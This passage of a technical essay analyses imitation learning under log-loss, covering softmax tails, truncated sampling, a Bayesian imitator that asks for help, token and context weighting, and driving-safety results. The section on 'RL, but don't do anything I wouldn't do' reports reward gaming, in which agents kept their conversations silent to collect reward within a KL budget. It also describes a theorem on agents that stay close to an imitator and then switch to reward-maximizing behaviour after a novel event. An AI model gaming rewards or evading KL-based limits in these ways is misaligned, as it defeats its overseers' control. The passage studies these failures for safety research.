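Rittler and Chaudhuri also control the expected log-loss by mixing the trained model with a small share of a uniform distribution over all possible outputs. This keeps the loss finite by giving a little probability to every output, including those nobody demonstrated.

### Why a softmax never reaches zero

Language models get a similar floor from their architecture. The function that turns the output layer's scores $z_a$ into probabilities is the *softmax*:

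$$q(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Softmax gives every token some probability in every context, because the exponential of any finite score is positive.

Training lowers the score of a token that never occurs, but more and more slowly. The derivative of the expected log-loss with respect to the token's score $z_a$ is $q(a) - p(a)$. This equals $q(a)$ when the demonstrator never produces the token, so it shrinks as the probability does. If training adjusts only this score, in small steps proportional to the derivative, $1/q(a)$ grows at a roughly constant rate, so each halving of the probability takes about as long as all the training before it.

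Tiny probabilities add up across a large vocabulary. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, their total probability is 5%. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) assumes for illustration that the tail of unlikely tokens holds 3%, and calculates that a text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly include one of them. One unsuitable token can spoil the rest of the text, because later tokens depend on it.

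### Cutting off the tail

Developers usually deal with the tail when the model generates text, not during training. The simplest tool is the temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$q_T(a) \propto q(a)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ the distribution is unchanged, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is more spread out.

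Suppose a model of the clerk is perfect except that it puts 4% of its probability on 1,000 absurd actions, in equal shares.

| | The clerk | Model as trained | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Ask for more information | 29% | 27.8% | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Refuse | 1% | 0.96% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Absurd actions | 0% | 4% | 0.0003% | 0% |
| Excess loss (nats) | 0 | 0.041 | 0.100 | infinite |

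Both methods remove the refusals along with the absurd actions. Judged by log-loss, the model was best before either change. An applicant might still prefer top-p, because it ended the absurd decisions and the lost refusals were few. A top-p threshold above 0.9504 and no higher than 0.96 would have kept the refusals and dropped only the absurd actions, but choosing it requires knowing how much of the tail is absurd. Keeping the top three actions would also have worked here, but Aboulalaâ points out that a fixed number fails elsewhere, because "The capital of France is" has one good continuation and "The story begins with" has many.

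Aboulalaâ interprets truncation as a correction for a misspecified tail. Nobody derived this correction from the data, and it means the output is no longer drawn from the distribution learned by minimizing log-loss. Still, according to the same paper, deployed chat systems normally sample with some temperature and top-p. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set a default temperature of 1.0 for developers but don't publish the settings of their own chat products. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

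*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) reports how much probability OPT-1.3B, a small language model, gave to all tokens except the most probable one as it generated text. At a temperature of 0.1, these alternatives together had less than 0.1% of the probability for more than four fifths of the generated tokens. At a temperature of 1, they had more than half for close to three fifths. According to the paper, these figures don't estimate typical use or carry over to other models. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) defines *mass leakage* by taking the smallest set of tokens that held, say, 95% of the probability before temperature was applied and measuring how much that set holds afterwards. That share rises toward 100% at temperatures below 1 and falls at temperatures above 1, as probability moves to less likely tokens. For a perfect model of the clerk,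 a temperature of 2 would raise refusals from 1% to 6.8%.

Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to recover variety that a model has lost. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) proves limits on how much a model's output can overlap with the demonstrator's at a given temperature. As the temperature rises, these limits fall toward the fraction of all possible token strings that the demonstrator ever produces, which is almost zero for ordinary text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits the underweighted tail in each context into valid and invalid continuations, and notes that a higher temperature may happen to raise the probability of the valid ones, but nothing makes it favor them.

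Temperature also acts on one token at a time, which gives different results from applying it to whole texts. Suppose 60% of a clerk's letters open with "Dear" and continue in one of ten equally common ways, while the other 40% open with "Hello" and all continue the same way. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole letters (a temperature of 0.5) would lower the share that open with "Dear" to 18%. Applying the same temperature token by token raises it to 69%.

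### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Truncation guesses that improbable actions are mistakes. An imitator could instead decline to act where it cannot tell what the demonstrator would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues construct one that works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible demonstrators, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each action it sees the demonstrator take.
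2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of themselves and all the candidates above them.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the candidates are the careful clerk (50% approve, 48% ask, 2% refuse) and the careless one (90%, 10% and 0%), with equal weights, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The lowest probabilities the two give each action are 50%, 10% and 0%, which add up to 60%, so the imitator consults the real clerk on the other 40% of requests. It never refuses on its own, because the careless clerk never refuses. A model trained by log-loss on the office's pooled records would refuse 1% of requests even when standing in for the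 careless clerk. If the first ten decisions are five approvals and five questions, the careless clerk's weight drops to 0.7%, below the cutoff, and the imitator then acts without consulting, using the careful clerk's probabilities.

As long as the real demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the imitator's own probability of taking any action is at most the demonstrator's. Otherwise, the action can happen only if the imitator asks the demonstrator to act and the demonstrator takes that action. If the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, the action's total probability is at most $1 + \theta$ times its probability under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero.

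Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, the real demonstrator always stays on the list, where $w$ is its prior weight. This bound is 90% in the example, and a smaller $\alpha$ would raise it but make the imitator ask more questions. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is finite over unlimited time, so the imitator asks less and less, though it may never stop.

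The factors of $1 + \theta$ can multiply over many steps, so events that are possible but unlikely need a separate theorem. If an event within $t$ steps has probability $P$ when the demonstrator acts throughout, the imitator's probability of causing it while the real demonstrator stays on the list has an upper bound that goes to zero as $P$ does. The bound grows roughly like $t^2$ and shrinks only like $1/(\ln(1/P))^3$. For the two clerks and 1,000 decisions, it falls below 1 only when $P$ is less than about $10^{-4900}$, so it gives no useful limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million accident. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

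Earlier guarantees assumed that the environment restarts, so the imitator can try again after a failure. This result covers a single history without restarts, provided that the environment reacts in the same way whoever acts. It also requires the list to contain the real demonstrator, which is often unrealistic by the paper's own account.

In a simulated example, the imitator did much better than the bounds guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each with fixed preferences about four features, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't fit. Some clients always want a particular feature, such as a Michelin star, and leave at the first restaurant without it. The imitator began with about 530,000 possible agents. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client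 left. The test was easy, because the possible agents included the true one and the preferences came from a small menu.

### Staying close to an imitator

If the base model for reward tuning copied the clerk perfectly, the penalty for straying from it would be infinite for anything the clerk never does. An ordinary imitator gives those actions a small probability, so the penalty is finite.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator never does $B$ and the base model does it 1% of the time. The base model is 0.01 nats from the demonstrator in forward KL. A tuned model identical to the base model has zero KL from it, but its reverse KL from the demonstrator is infinite. The tuned model can therefore be arbitrarily far from the demonstrator even when both are close to the base model. Tuning can also raise the probability of $B$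 to 1, for a one-time KL penalty of 4.6 nats against this base model.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The proof pairs each model with a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$, then pursues near-maximal reward. If describing the event, the reward and one number needed to search for the strategy takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Until $E$ happens, the two assign the same probability to every record, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however many records there are. Once $E$ happens, an agent can switch to the reward-maximizing strategy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits.

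For the clerk's office, $E$ might be the arrival of the first Welsh file, and the twin might refuse everyone afterwards. If the description takes 20 bits, the switch adds about 14 nats of KL divergence, even if no clerk would ever act that way. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other measures of distance do worse. A limit on total variation distance would let an agent move probability onto its highest-reward action, even if the distance were measured from a perfect copy of the demonstrator that never takes that action.

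They tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral, a 2023 language model. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was a separate classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats of reverse KL from Mixtral for each 256-token episode.

The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of their allowance of nats in the first few turns to start this pattern, and continuing it took few more. An allowance of 20 nats also let them switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

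| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

If one conversation in 22,000 is of a certain kind, a model that always imitated that kind would be 10 nats from the whole collection. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral. Their doubt is plausible, but nobody has counted such teachers. In longer episodes the agent was silent at least as often, even though the same budget covered more tokens, so a small penalty per token can conceal a large change in behavior.

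The experiment covers only part of the theorem. The theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they maximize reward, but silence was simple for reasons other than high reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The results come from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the imitator that asks for help. As long as the real demonstrator is on its list, this imitator never assigns a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a tuned model's reverse KL from the imitator is at least as large as its reverse KL from the demonstrator. Any limit on the first is therefore also a limit on the second. The tuned model must sometimes decline to act, and nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model. An obvious candidate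 is to train several models and look for disagreement among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of what the demonstrator would do.

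## How is the remaining error divided among tokens and actions?

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token could come from a model that is slightly wrong on every token, or from one that is perfect on 99 tokens in 100 and has an excess loss of one nat on the other. Training removes these two kinds of error at very different speeds.

### Frequency times error

The chain rule splits the excess loss of whole texts into one term for each position. If we group the positions that share a context, the average per token is

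$$\sum_x f(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the share of positions in the demonstrator's texts that have context $x$. The most that training can gain in a context is therefore its frequency times the nats still missing there. A context at one position in 1,000 with an excess of 2 nats contributes 0.002, and so does a context at one position in ten with an excess of 0.02. If the demonstrator always writes the same token in each, the model gives that token a probability of 14% in the rare context and 98% in the common one.

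To see how training responds, write the log-loss on a recorded token $y$ in terms of the scores $z$ that go into the softmax:

$$-\ln q(y) = -z_y + \ln \sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

The derivative of the second part with respect to $z_a$ is $e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$, which is $q(a)$. The first part adds −1 if $a$ is the recorded token and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, the derivative is $q(a) - p(a)$, the model's probability minus the demonstrator's. In the average over contexts, each context $x$ contributes $f(x)\,(q(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x))$.

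For the model that gives the clerk's actions 60%, 39% and 1%, the derivatives are −0.10, +0.10 and 0. Training moves scores against the derivative, so it raises the score for approving and lowers the score for asking by equal amounts. The loss in a context can grow without limit, but the derivative for any one score never exceeds the context's frequency in size, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

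### One parameter for two kinds of case

Suppose 99% of cases at a junction are routine and 1% are hazardous, and a driver proceeds in 90% of the routine cases and 10% of the hazardous ones. The model has a single parameter, so it must give proceeding the same probability in both kinds of case. By moment matching, the best probability is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892.

| | Share of cases | Driver proceeds | Model proceeds | Excess loss (nats) | Added to the average | Push on the score |
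|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 90% | 89.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.0079 |
| Hazardous | 1% | 10% | 89.2% | 1.69 | 0.0169 | +0.0079 |

The hazardous cases account for 98% of the excess loss, but the average loss is only 0.017 nats above the entropy of 0.325 nats. The parameter doesn't move because the gradients from the two kinds of cases cancel, with an error of 0.8 percentage points in the routine cases balancing an error of 79 points in the hazardous ones.

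Adding a second parameter that adjusts the score only in hazardous cases lets the model represent the driver exactly, but it still learns the two kinds of case at different speeds. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of proceeding in both and is trained with gradient steps of size 1. After 12 steps it proceeds in 85% of routine cases and 84% of hazardous ones, because the shared score has risen and the adjustment has hardly moved. The hazardous rate peaks at about 86%, returns to 50% after about 360 steps and takes more than 1,500 to fall to 15%. Stopping after 50 steps would give a model with a low average loss that was worse in hazardous cases than the untrained one.

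### Frequent patterns first

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how quickly gradient descent trains a model that predicts each word from the one before it. They use squared error, which makes the mathematics exact. Each step shrinks the error in predicting what follows a given word by a fraction proportional to that word's frequency. In ordinary text, the $k$th most common word is roughly $1/k$ times as frequent as the most common one (*Zipf's law*). At the step size they analyze, the error for the 10,000th most common word therefore takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The number of steps needed to reach a small overall error grows almost in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

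How much context a pattern needs also affects when a model learns it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an earlier study of five training runs of a small GPT-2 model. Early in training, the model's probabilities correlated most closely with the frequencies of single words, then with those of word pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five words. Long patterns are also rarer than short ones, so either rarity or context length could explain this order. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) separates the two in an experiment with an artificial language. Otherwise identical facts were randomly assigned to constructions where the deciding evidence is either nearby or far back in the context. The model learned the facts with distant evidence later.

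Average loss falls smoothly during training, but the loss on individual tokens falls in steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes, and a given token's drop came at a similar time in separate runs. The timing differed between tokens, with many dropping early and fewer and fewer later, and this distribution of times was enough to reconstruct the slope of the average curve. Late in training, a tiny improvement in average loss can therefore come from a large improvement on a few tokens.

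### Optimizers and rare tokens

Most developers use adaptive optimizers such as Adam instead of plain gradient descent. These divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent derivatives were. Kunstner and Bach study a simplified version that moves every parameter by the same amount, whatever the size of its derivative. When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size. They estimate that this gives a 100-fold speedup at common vocabulary sizes.

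This speed can come at the cost of accuracy on rare tokens. A rare token's score gets a small push down, of size $q(a)$, in every batch without the token, and a much larger push up when the token appears. Plain gradient descent adds these up, and they balance where the model's probability equals the true frequency. An adaptive optimizer divides the large push by an estimate that the same push has just inflated. The estimate then decays, so the small downward pushes count for more and more. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that the balance point is then below the true frequency. For a token that appears at regular intervals, the ratio of the model's probability to the true one approaches

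$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer's estimate fades. The ratio is 0.77 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.03 at $\kappa = 10$. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change it. The minimum of the log-loss is still at the demonstrator's probabilities, but the optimizer settles somewhere else.

With batches of 4,096 tokens and one common setting, $\kappa$ reaches 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 82,000. With batches of a million tokens, $\kappa$ reaches 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million, so large-scale training is much less exposed to the bias. Kar's experiments are small. In a context-free model with 5,000 tokens that arrived at random, the bias at high $\kappa$ was larger than the formula predicts. Near $\kappa = 5$, rare tokens typically ended up with about 3% of their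 true probability, compared with 22% under the formula.

### One decision among hundreds of words

Suppose one token of the clerk's letter states the decision and the other 300 are wording. If the model's excess loss is 0.5 nats on the decision and 0.01 on each wording token, the wording contributes 3 nats, six times as much as the decision. Lowering the excess on each wording token to 0.008 would reduce the total by 0.6 nats, more than removing all the excess on the decision would. Predicting the decision badly also doesn't raise the loss on later tokens, because in training those tokens follow the decision the clerk actually made.

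The same problem arises in recommendation systems that generate an item's code one token at a time. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026) points out that an error in any early token makes the whole recommendation wrong, although log-loss weights every position equally. The paper therefore gives earlier tokens larger weights.

Longer documents also get more weight, because training usually adds up the loss over all tokens. A 10,000-token report influences the model 100 times as much as a 100-token note with the same error per token. Some trainers average the loss within each document first, which gives a decision sent as a one-token reply 301 times the weight of the same decision in the clerk's 301-token letter.

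Splitting a word into more tokens doesn't by itself change its weight in the loss, but trainers allocate training data by token count. If a tokenizer splits Welsh letters into twice as many tokens as English letters, and the trainer gives each language half the tokens, the model sees half as many Welsh decisions as English ones.

### Choosing which tokens count

If a limited model spreads its errors badly, an obvious remedy is to multiply each token's loss by a weight. A weight that depends only on the context, such as the token's position, leaves the demonstrator's distribution as the optimum, because each context still has its minimum in the same place. A weight $w(a)$ that depends on which token occurred moves the optimum to

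$$q(a) \propto w(a)\,p(a).$$

If the clerk's refusals count ten times as much as the other actions, the best model refuses 9.2% of requests instead of 1%.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early method for selecting training tokens in *Rho-1*. They continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of them, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. They then trained a reference model on selected high-quality text, and trained only on the 60% of tokens on which the model in training did worst compared with the reference. Average accuracy on nine mathematical tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same pages.

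Much of that gain probably came from the reference model's data. A token passes the filter when the reference gave it much more probability than the model did, so the filter pulls the model toward the reference. The reference was a better demonstrator because it had learned from curated mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference on the same web pages as the model, the best version gained only 3.3 points on six tests, so selection helped a little even without new information.

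Wang and colleagues gave more weight to whole samples of text with many tokens whose loss was due to drop in the next stretch of training, and validation loss fell 11% faster. To stop models from memorizing text word for word, Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, gave more weight to tokens that are frequent in one text but rare across texts. Across five models that they fine-tuned by adjusting a small number of added parameters, the longest memorized passages became 14% shorter on average. When they adjusted every parameter of the smallest model, the reduction was 58%. Perplexity on new text stayed about the same, although such weights shift the optimum toward distinctive words.

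Methods for fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems often weight each recorded token according to the probability the model gives it. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such rules. The table also shows where a model that starts as a perfect copy of the clerk would end up under each rule.

| Rule | Weight on the recorded token | Clerk's copy ends at (approve / ask / refuse) | Score, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Score, DeepSeekMath-7B |
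|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | 1 | 70 / 29 / 1 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| Focal loss | $(1-q)^\gamma$, highest for unlikely tokens | 60 / 38 / 2 (for $\gamma = 1$) | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DFT | $q$, highest for likely tokens | 100 / 0 / 0 | 29.3 | 15.7 |
| TrimSFT | highest when the token is about 4.5 times as probable as its nearest rival | 100 / 0 / 0 | 31.8 | 15.5 |

(Scores are average percentages of correct answers on five sets of mathematics problems.)

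DFT's result for the clerk follows from the gradient of its loss. The derivative of $-\ln q$ is minus the derivative of $q$, divided by $q$. DFT multiplies this by the weight $q$, which cancels the division, so training raises $q$ itself, which is the improper linear score. TrimSFT, which Jia and colleagues propose, has a similar effect. At the clerk's own probabilities, it gives a refusal less than a hundred-billionth of full weight.

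Dropping the less likely continuations helps a model reach a problem's one right answer, but it doesn't make the model a better copy of the people who wrote the solutions. Jia and colleagues also tested a version that reduced the weight only on tokens the model already predicted easily, and that version did worse than ordinary log-loss. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and those tokens carry rare behavior.

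A weight based on the model's current predictions can reinforce those predictions. *PriFT* (2026) compared weights from the model in training with weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and the frozen copy gave better results under every rule it tested. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, apply selection to distillation because matching every token can overwhelm a small student. They found that the student was most uncertain near the start of its reasoning, so their method concentrates the teacher's feedback there and on tokens where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident. Their students beat the teacher in four cases, but the method also changes the loss in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole improvement.

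### What happens to rare but useful demonstrations

When log-loss training succeeds, it preserves rare kinds of demonstration at their true frequency. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows both the value and the limit of this. Its main task is to multiply $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. A share $p$ of the demonstrations multiply the numbers one at a time, writing down every intermediate result, and the rest give only the answer. Learning from the long demonstrations is easy, but learning to give the answer in one step is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

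The trained models wrote long, correct solutions with probability $p$, which Tsilivis and colleagues attribute to the loss being proper. Otherwise they guessed, so sampled answers were right $(1+p)/2$ of the time. But when the models always took the most probable token, they guessed every time unless $p$ was above about one third. This threshold comes from the second token. A long solution starts with the first number, and so do half of the short answers, by chance. After that first token, the model continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, so continuing is more probable only if $p > 1/3$. At $p = 0.25$ and 50 numbers, models that always took the most probable token were still only 50% accurate after more than 12 million training examples.

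Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% almost immediately. In the simplest version, the model generates solutions and is trained with log-loss on only the correct ones. All the long solutions are correct but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. If 1% of the model's solutions are long at the start, more than a third are long after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Log-loss training improved accuracy, but it leveled off below that of a model trained with full reasoning in every example. Reinforcement learning then quickly closed the gap.

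This worked because the model had learned to write long solutions through imitation, though it rarely wrote them. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model to multiply seven-digit numbers with worked steps in 10% of the examples, it never learned the steps, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. The same doubling would spread any rare behavior that a mistaken reward scored twice as highly as the alternative.

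## Does log-loss notice rare decisions with high stakes?

A context adds to the excess loss according to how often it comes up and how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrator's. The harm from wrong decisions also depends on what they cost. If taking action $a$ in context $x$ costs $c(x,a)$, the model does more harm per decision than the demonstrator by

$$\sum_x f(x) \sum_a \big(q(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x)\big)\, c(x,a),$$

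which is frequency times error times cost, added up. Nothing in log-loss corresponds to $c$. The records show what the demonstrator did, not what it would have cost to do something else. A trainer who thinks a missed refusal is a disaster and one who thinks it is a trifle will therefore get the same model from the same records.

The driver at the junction proceeds in 90% of routine cases and 10% of hazardous ones, and 1% of cases are hazardous. Suppose Model A matches the driver exactly in hazardous cases but proceeds too rarely in routine ones, and Model B matches the driver exactly in routine cases but proceeds far too often in hazardous ones. The penalty is 1 unit for stopping in a routine case, which causes a few seconds of delay, and 1,000 units for driving into a hazard.

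| | Proceeds, routine | Proceeds, hazardous | Excess loss (nats) | Extra harm per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83.6% | 10% | 0.0169 | 640 |
| Model B | 90% | 89.2% | 0.0169 | 79,200 |

The two models have the same loss, about 5% above the driver's entropy, but Model B does more than 120 times as much extra harm. If we swapped the two harm values, Model A would be the dangerous one, and neither loss would change. A perfect copy of the driver would do no extra harm, but it would still drive into ten hazards per 10,000 cases, because the driver does.

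### The price of the worst-case bound

Log-loss doesn't need to account for stakes if the model gets close enough to the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that if no outcome does more than $R$ harm, the model's extra harm is at most $R$ times its Hellinger distance from the demonstrator, so enough demonstrations will make the extra harm as small as we like.

That number can be enormous. With a million candidate models and 100,000 sequences, the distance was at most 0.018. If the worst outcome costs 10,000 units, the guarantee permits 183 units of extra harm per sequence. That is no assurance to someone whose ordinary decisions are worth a unit or two. The guarantee improves if we know more about the demonstrator:

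| What we know about the demonstrator | Extra harm permitted after 100,000 sequences | Sequences needed to reduce it to 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 183 units | 3.4 billion |
| Always does the same in the same situation | 14 units | 1.4 million |
| Never causes the disaster | 3.4 units | 340,000 |

The last row assumes that the disaster is the only outcome with a cost, and follows from the 0.034% limit on undemonstrated behavior. A demonstrator who sometimes causes the disaster needs a more general limit. Sorting sequences into disasters and the rest can't increase the Hellinger distance, so if the demonstrator causes a disaster with probability $d$ and the model with probability $m$, then

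$$\sqrt{m} \le \sqrt{d} + D_{\mathsf{H}}.$$

If the driver causes a disaster in one sequence in a million, the model's disaster rate $m$ can be as high as 0.037%, about 370 times the driver's rate. It would take about 200 million sequences to guarantee that the model causes at most twice as many disasters as the driver.

These are worst-case limits, and a trained model may do much better. They also assume that the model class contains the demonstrator. A trainer could instead test the model and count disasters, but it would take about 3 million tests without a disaster to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

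### Weights on contexts

A trainer could weight the loss on each record by how much the decision matters. If the model can represent the driver's behavior, weights that depend only on the context don't move the optimum, and mainly change how fast training reaches it. The model with a shared score and a separate adjustment for hazardous cases needed more than 1,500 gradient steps to bring its rate of proceeding in those cases down to 15%. If each hazardous case counts 100 times, it needs 24 steps.

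For a model that can't represent the driver, the weights change where training ends. The model with one parameter has to proceed equally often in both kinds of case. With a weight of $w$ on hazardous cases, its best probability of proceeding is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01\,w \times 0.1}{0.99 + 0.01\,w}.$$

| Weight on hazardous cases | Proceeds in both kinds of case | Routine stops per 10,000 cases | Drives into hazards per 10,000 cases |
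|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 1,069 | 89 |
| 10 | 82.7% | 1,717 | 83 |
| 100 | 49.8% | 4,970 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 8,197 | 17 |
| (The driver) | 90% and 10% | 990 | 10 |

A weight of 100 gives the two kinds of case almost equal influence, so the model proceeds about half the time in both. It still drives into five times as many hazards as the driver does, and it stops at half of the routine junctions. Changing the weight reduces errors in one kind of case by increasing them in the other, and avoiding this compromise would take a model that can tell the two kinds apart.

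Heavy weights also make training noisier. If 100 of 10,000 records are hazardous and each gets a weight of 100, while the rest keep a weight of 1, the hazardous records make up about half the total weight. An estimate that depends on all the cases is then about as noisy as one from 390 unweighted records. A large model could also lower its loss by memorizing those 100 records.

Someone has to choose the weights, which brings back a proxy for what people want. But a mistake in a context weight does less damage than a mistake in a reward, because the weights mark where accuracy matters and the driver still supplies the right action. An agent that minimized the junction costs above would never move, because those costs leave out the value of arriving. Always stopping costs 9,900 units per 10,000 cases, compared with 10,990 for the driver. If the same costs are used as weights, the one-parameter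 imitator still proceeds in at least 10% of cases, because its rate of proceeding must lie between the driver's two rates.

### Weights on actions

Weights on actions, by contrast, move the optimum to $q(a) \propto w(a)\,p(a)$. This is why counting the clerk's refusals ten times raised them from 1% to 9.2%. If a trainer counted every stop ten times to make a car safer, the best model would stop in 98.9% of hazardous cases instead of 90%, but also in 52.6% of routine ones instead of 10%.

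This optimum has the same form as the one for a learned reward with a KL penalty, $q(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$. Counting refusals ten times is equivalent to adding a reward of $\beta \ln 10$ for refusing, or 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. The choice of weights can therefore go wrong in the same ways as the choice of a reward. But a trainer who knows the weights can undo the change by dividing the model's probabilities by them and rescaling, which gives back 70%, 29% and 1%. This lets the trainer focus training on refusals without making the model refuse more often.

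Selecting recordings by their outcomes can also change the target. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data consist almost entirely of interactions that ended safely. Suppose drivers who meet a hazard drive into it 10% of the time, 5% of those drives end in a crash, and the dataset omits the crashes. A model that imitates the drivers will drive into the hazard 9.5% of the time, which does no harm. But a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next so that a car can compare possible actions, will learn that driving into a hazard never causes a crash. According to the paper, existing world models struggle to predict how collisions unfold.

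### Rare cases in driving

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on weighting, because researchers can count crashes in simulation. In the Waymo study *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving models on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The imitation model used log-loss over 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. In some runs, the researchers trained only on the hardest segments, which is close to giving the easy contexts zero weight.

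To find hard segments, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled examples to predict whether an existing planner would have a collision or near miss, so the weights were also learned from human judgments. They also tested imitation combined with a reward that only penalized getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

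| Training method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Reward only | Hardest 10% | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |

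Training on only the hardest 10% of the data reduced failures on the hardest tests by two fifths without raising the overall failure rate. With unlimited data and a model that could represent the drivers' behavior, selecting hard examples should have made no difference, so the model trained on all the data was probably still far from its optimum in the hard cases. Training on only the hardest 1% left too little data, and that model did worse than the 10% model both on the hardest tests and overall.

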